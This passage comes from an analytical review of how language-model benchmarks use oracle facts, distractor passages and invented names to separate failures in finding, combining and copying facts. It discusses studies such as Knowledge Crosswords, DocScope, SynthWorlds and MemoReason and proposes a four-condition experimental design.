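For nanochat with one distractor, *c* is 22.6%, *d* is 19.4% and *h* is 44.7%, so the search has to succeed only about 13% of the time. The threshold is higher for a model that answers more questions correctly without a passage. A hypothetical model that scores 60% with no passage, 50% with distractors alone and 90% with the right passage among distractors would need a 25% success rate. The calculation assumes the search works equally well on questions the model can and cannot answer by itself.

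Text supporting a false answer does much more harm than topical text without the answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 6 points lower with the right passage and text supporting a false answer than with no passage, and Qwen2 7B scored 9 points lower. Adding topical text without the answer left both models more than 30 points above their scores with no passage. The confounding triples in Knowledge Crosswords also left at least a good part of the benefit intact. Under all seven prompts, the noisy passage raised GPT-3.5's full-credit score on hard problems by at least 24 points.

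## How far an oracle score can be trusted as a ceiling

Both views of why models fail rest on comparisons with oracle facts. If a model scores much lower with a noisy passage than with oracle facts, it seems to have failed to find or combine facts. If the two scores are close, it seems to have lacked only the facts. Both inferences assume that the oracle score shows what the model could do with the right facts, but studies build their oracle prompts in very different ways.

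An oracle that gives too much away makes a model look worse at using facts. GPT-3.5 scored 24.8% on hard Knowledge Crosswords problems without facts, 55.4% with the noisy passage and 82.2% with oracle facts, so it recovered 53% of the possible gain. If an oracle that left some work to the model had produced a score of 70%, the recovered share would have been 30.6 / 45.2, or 68%, with the same answers to the noisy-passage prompts. An oracle that leaves out something useful also raises the recovered share, and can push it above 100%.

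### What an oracle prompt contains

| Oracle | Content of the prompt | Work left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in constraints, in Knowledge Crosswords | Every constraint, with the answer in place of the blank | Copy the answer |
| Oracle hint, in the test on family relations | The relation that the question asks for | Copy the answer |
| Isolated facts, in the same test | The true relations from the story | Link them |
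| Gold passages, used by Xia | The passages that annotators marked as support | Read them and link the facts |
| Source page, used by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | A whole Wikipedia page | Find the entries and arrange them |
| Answer-free hint, in the KAIST experiment | A missing fact or an approach | Finish the solution |

An oracle turns the task into copying if the model can fill each blank by matching one line of the problem with one line of the supplied facts. In the problem about *The Human Contract*, the oracle prompt has four triples and four constraints in the same order, and they differ only where the constraints have blanks. The *Prom Night* constraint normally excludes none of the three actors, but the oracle prompt lists only Idris Elba for that film, so the same constraint gives the answer.

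A model given a gold passage or source page can also answer by copying if the question asks for a single fact that the text contains. It has more work to do when the answer depends on several facts.

GPT-3.5 still failed 17.8% of the hard problems when the prompt contained the answers. Neither missing facts nor difficulty in combining facts can explain these failures. The model may have preferred an option it recognised or misread the prompt. With the noisy passage, it failed 44.6%. If these include all the problems it failed when given the answers, about two fifths of the failures that look like poor reasoning over the network have some other cause.

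### Supplying pages, then regions, then facts

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) supplies evidence in layers instead of relying on a single oracle. The study collected 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents averaging 51 pages, and discarded questions that models could answer without the document. Thirteen annotators then marked the pages that support each answer, the regions on those pages, and the facts in each region.

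Four models answered with the whole document and then in three further conditions, each adding to the last:

1. The prompt contained only the gold pages.
2. It also gave the position of each gold region on the page.
3. It also listed the facts from each region as short statements.

The gold pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a weaker open model, by 11.6. The regions added little. The facts produced the largest gain in all four models, bringing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0% and Ministral 3 8B to 78.6%. On whole documents those two models scored about 70% and 36%, so the layers together narrowed the gap between them from about 34 points to 13.4.

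Feng and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is extracting facts accurately from the page. Their review of nearly 200 errors supports this: when a model had found the right region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors came from misreading a table, a chart or other text. However, when a question asks for one value in a chart, the third condition also reveals the answer, because that value is the fact. The average question has about five facts, so many questions require combining them. A breakdown by number of facts would show how much of the gain came from copying the answer.

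They attribute the remaining gap between the models to reasoning ability. Both models had the same facts, so the supplied evidence cannot explain the 13.4-point difference. Grading error may account for some of the 8 points Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed, since the grading model disagreed with people on nearly 3% of a sample of 150 answers.

When stronger models received only the pages they needed (the gold pages), their answers improved, but they often marked the supporting regions less accurately. Given a whole document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked its evidence in a table with two large boxes that happened to include the right row. Given only the gold page, it drew one small box around the wrong row. An oracle prompt can therefore make one part of a task harder while making the rest easier.

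### When the recovered share is valid

Xia shows why the recovered share is meaningful only if the oracle score is higher than the score without facts. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. If the oracle score is lower, a helpful passage gets a negative share.

This happened in Xia's own tests, which sorted questions into groups by type and calculated the share for each group. In 10 of the 38 groups of questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did no better with gold passages than without them. Taken together, its scores in these groups were 74.2% without facts, 82.5% with retrieved passages and 70.3% with gold passages. The retrieved passages raised the score by 8.3 points, but the formula gives

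recovered share = (82.5 − 74.2) / (70.3 − 74.2) = −213%

All the invalid groups contained comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. Such a question has only two likely answers, so a model can often guess it. Xia leaves these groups out of the average, so the recovered share describes only questions on which gold passages help. The excluded groups contained 13 to 16 of the 200 questions for each of the three main models, and small groups vary a lot by chance. With 500 questions, 3 to 8 of 46 groups were invalid.

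A model can score higher than even a valid oracle. On a set of generated texts, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.3% with gold passages and 97.5% with passages from a search, or 108% of the supposed maximum. Xia explains that annotators may leave out a neighbouring sentence, another name for the same person, or a second passage that repeats the evidence, all of which a search may return. Xia therefore calls the oracle a reference, and caps the recovered share at 100% in the summary tables while keeping the original values.

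The table shows the capped shares for all five open-weight models, which have 8 to 24 billion parameters. The generated texts have up to 16,000 tokens. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki in the table) require facts from several passages. Each model received either the whole text or the three chunks that best matched the question.

| Model | Generated, whole | Generated, 3 chunks | HotpotQA, whole | HotpotQA, 3 chunks | 2Wiki, whole | 2Wiki, 3 chunks |
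|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 98% | 91% | 64% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% | 99% | 79% | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 84% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 63% | 100% | 81% | 54% | 60% | 31% |

Retrieved chunks worked better than the whole text on the generated texts but worse on both sets of multi-hop questions. Xia attributes the worse results to the search, which often missed one of the passages a question needed. A better search that returned 16 chunks raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 37.8% to 46.8%, but the model still did better with the whole text (54.9%).

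The shares for whole generated texts may be low because the models received only about the last 5,000 tokens of each prompt. That would produce the pattern seen in a larger run, where Qwen2.5-14B recovered 100% of the gain at 4,000 tokens, 60% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000. The other two models in that run had almost the same shares at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. At 32,000, all three recovered almost nothing unless the evidence lay in the last fifth of the text. Xia set the models to accept 32,768 tokens, so the prompts should not have been cut short, and a strong preference for recent text is another possible explanation. Checking how many tokens each model processed would show whether the prompts were cut.

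The recovered share also misses failures that occur in both conditions. With gold passages alone, the five models scored 76–83% on HotpotQA and 72–80% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Strict scoring explains some of the shortfall, and the models' failure to link the passages probably explains much of the rest. A model that cannot link two facts will fail with either gold or retrieved passages, but its recovered share may still be 100%. The gap between the oracle score and a perfect score is therefore better evidence of how well a model combines facts than the recovered share is.

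### Weaknesses in the Knowledge Crosswords scores

The oracle score in Knowledge Crosswords comes from one model and one prompt. GPT-3.5 reached 82.2% on hard problems with the answers filled in, but GPT-4 reached 94.2% with the noisy passage and Staged Prompting, so 82.2% is not a ceiling for the benchmark. It can't be trusted as a ceiling for GPT-3.5 either, because Ding and colleagues measured it only with a zero-shot prompt, and Verify-All worked better on the same hard problems.

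The missing responses make these scores less reliable. GPT-3.5 finished 755 of the 869 easy problems without facts and 759 with the passage, so each score leaves out about 13% of them. On hard problems, the scores leave out 5% without facts and 9% with the passage. The unfinished problems are probably those with the most constraints, since their prompts are longest.

We can calculate the widest possible range for the gain from the published scores. The gain is smallest if every unfinished response would have been right without facts and wrong with them, and largest if the reverse is true.

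| Problems | Published gain | Lowest possible gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.6 points | 19.1 points | 44.9 points |
| Hard | 30.6 points | 22.0 points | 35.7 points |

Neither extreme is likely, but the ranges overlap so much that the missing responses alone could reverse the small difference between easy and hard problems.

The hard set also leaves out the many networks in which no blank can have hard wrong options. A blank can have them only if one of its relations has several true answers, as a film has several actors. Differences between the easy and hard scores, including the oracle scores, may therefore partly reflect which networks are in each set.

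Some answers may not be unique, and the rule for hard options makes this problem more serious. A fact missing from YAGO matters only if it makes a supposedly wrong option correct, which is more likely on hard problems because their wrong options already satisfy at least one constraint. Such an error would lower the score on prompts without facts much more than the oracle score, because the oracle prompt names the expected answer. It would therefore inflate the oracle gain, particularly on hard problems.

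YAGO is public and covers well-known people and films, so models probably saw many of its facts in training. GPT-3.5 solved 57.1% of the easy problems without any facts in the prompt. When it solved a problem with the passage, it may still have filled some of the blanks from memory.

### Studies that use invented names

Two recent studies measure how much memory contributes by giving models the same problems with real names and with invented ones.

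In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) started from 161,000 facts in Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organisations consistently. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then generated two matching sets of documents, one with the original names and one with the new names, and 1,200 questions that each require two to four linked facts.

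Without documents, the six models Gu and colleagues tested had an F1 of about 20% on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones. When the prompt contained ten documents, a mix of the right ones and distractors, the models did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from training sometimes distracts a model from the text in the prompt. When a search program had to find the documents, the models still did better on the real names, mainly because the search worked less well on unfamiliar names. An experiment on combining facts should therefore put the facts in the prompt.

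In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) got a different result with text about famous subjects. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictional versions with different names, dates and numbers. They used rules to make sure that figures still added up and events stayed in order.

All nine models were less accurate on the fictional versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3% and made nearly 1.8 times as many errors. Among questions whose answers changed with the names, accuracy fell most, by 7 to 16 points, on those that required inference other than arithmetic or dates. Extra thinking did not remove the gap in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

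The models seldom failed by giving the real answer from memory, which accounted for only 1.0–3.2% of failures on reasoning questions. Familiar names seem to help a model work through a text in some less direct way, but Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

A difference in source texts could explain the two studies' results. The *MemoReason* texts come directly from Wikipedia, so a model may have nearly memorized the originals, whereas a language model wrote both versions of the *SynthWorlds* documents. Either way, when the text is supplied, the effect of invented names is small compared with the 20-point advantage that real names gave without documents.

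*MemoReason* also shows that replacing only some of the names is risky. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose to about half, then partly recovered when everything was fictional. Text that mixes real people with false claims about them contradicts facts in the model's training data.

### A better design

An experiment with invented names, as proposed earlier, should give the same problems to the same model in four conditions:

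| Condition | Facts in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | None | Measures guessing |
| Irrelevant facts | Triples about other invented people, as many as in the noisy condition | Measures the effect of a longer prompt |
| Noisy facts | The relevant triples and confounding ones | Measures the gain under realistic conditions |
| Answer-free oracle facts | Only the relevant triples, in random order | Measures how well the model combines facts |

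The oracle condition needs one further rule to prevent copying: at least two options must satisfy every constraint on a blank. Suppose that a blank must be someone who married Aldo Fenwick and acted in *The Copper Ferry*, both invented, and the options are Castell, Dorrow and Rudge. The prompt contains four facts:

- Castell married Fenwick.
- Dorrow married Fenwick.
- Castell acted in *The Copper Ferry*.
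- Rudge acted in *The Copper Ferry*.

No single fact gives the answer, but only Castell satisfies both constraints. The invented world's facts are complete by definition, so a short program can confirm that every problem has exactly one answer. The same program would solve every problem from the supplied facts, so the true ceiling is 100%.

In the first two conditions, a score above chance would mean that something gives the answers away. In the Dick Powell problem, for example, one blank is a person's gender, which a model could guess from an invented first name. A score below chance with irrelevant facts might mean that the model had started refusing to answer.

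It would also be worth keeping the filled-in constraints from Knowledge Crosswords as a fifth condition, to check how reliably a model copies. The shortfall from a perfect score then splits into three parts:

copying errors = 100 − score with filled-in constraints

combining errors = score with filled-in constraints − score with answer-free oracle facts

finding errors = score with answer-free oracle facts − score with noisy facts

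For GPT-3.5 on the hard problems, the first part is 17.8 points. The other two total 26.8 points, but we can't separate them using the published scores because there is no condition between the noisy passage and the filled-in answers. If accuracy with the answer-free oracle were the 70% supposed above, combining would account for 12.2 points and finding for 14.6.

The split between finding errors and combining errors is approximate. An answer-free prompt is longer than one with only the filled-in constraints, so some errors counted as combining errors may be reading errors. The noisy prompt may also add plausible candidates that make combining harder, and the resulting errors would count as finding errors.

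Running the same problems with real names under the answer-free oracle would also show whether familiar names help a model combine facts, as *MemoReason* suggests, or hinder it, as *SynthWorlds* suggests.
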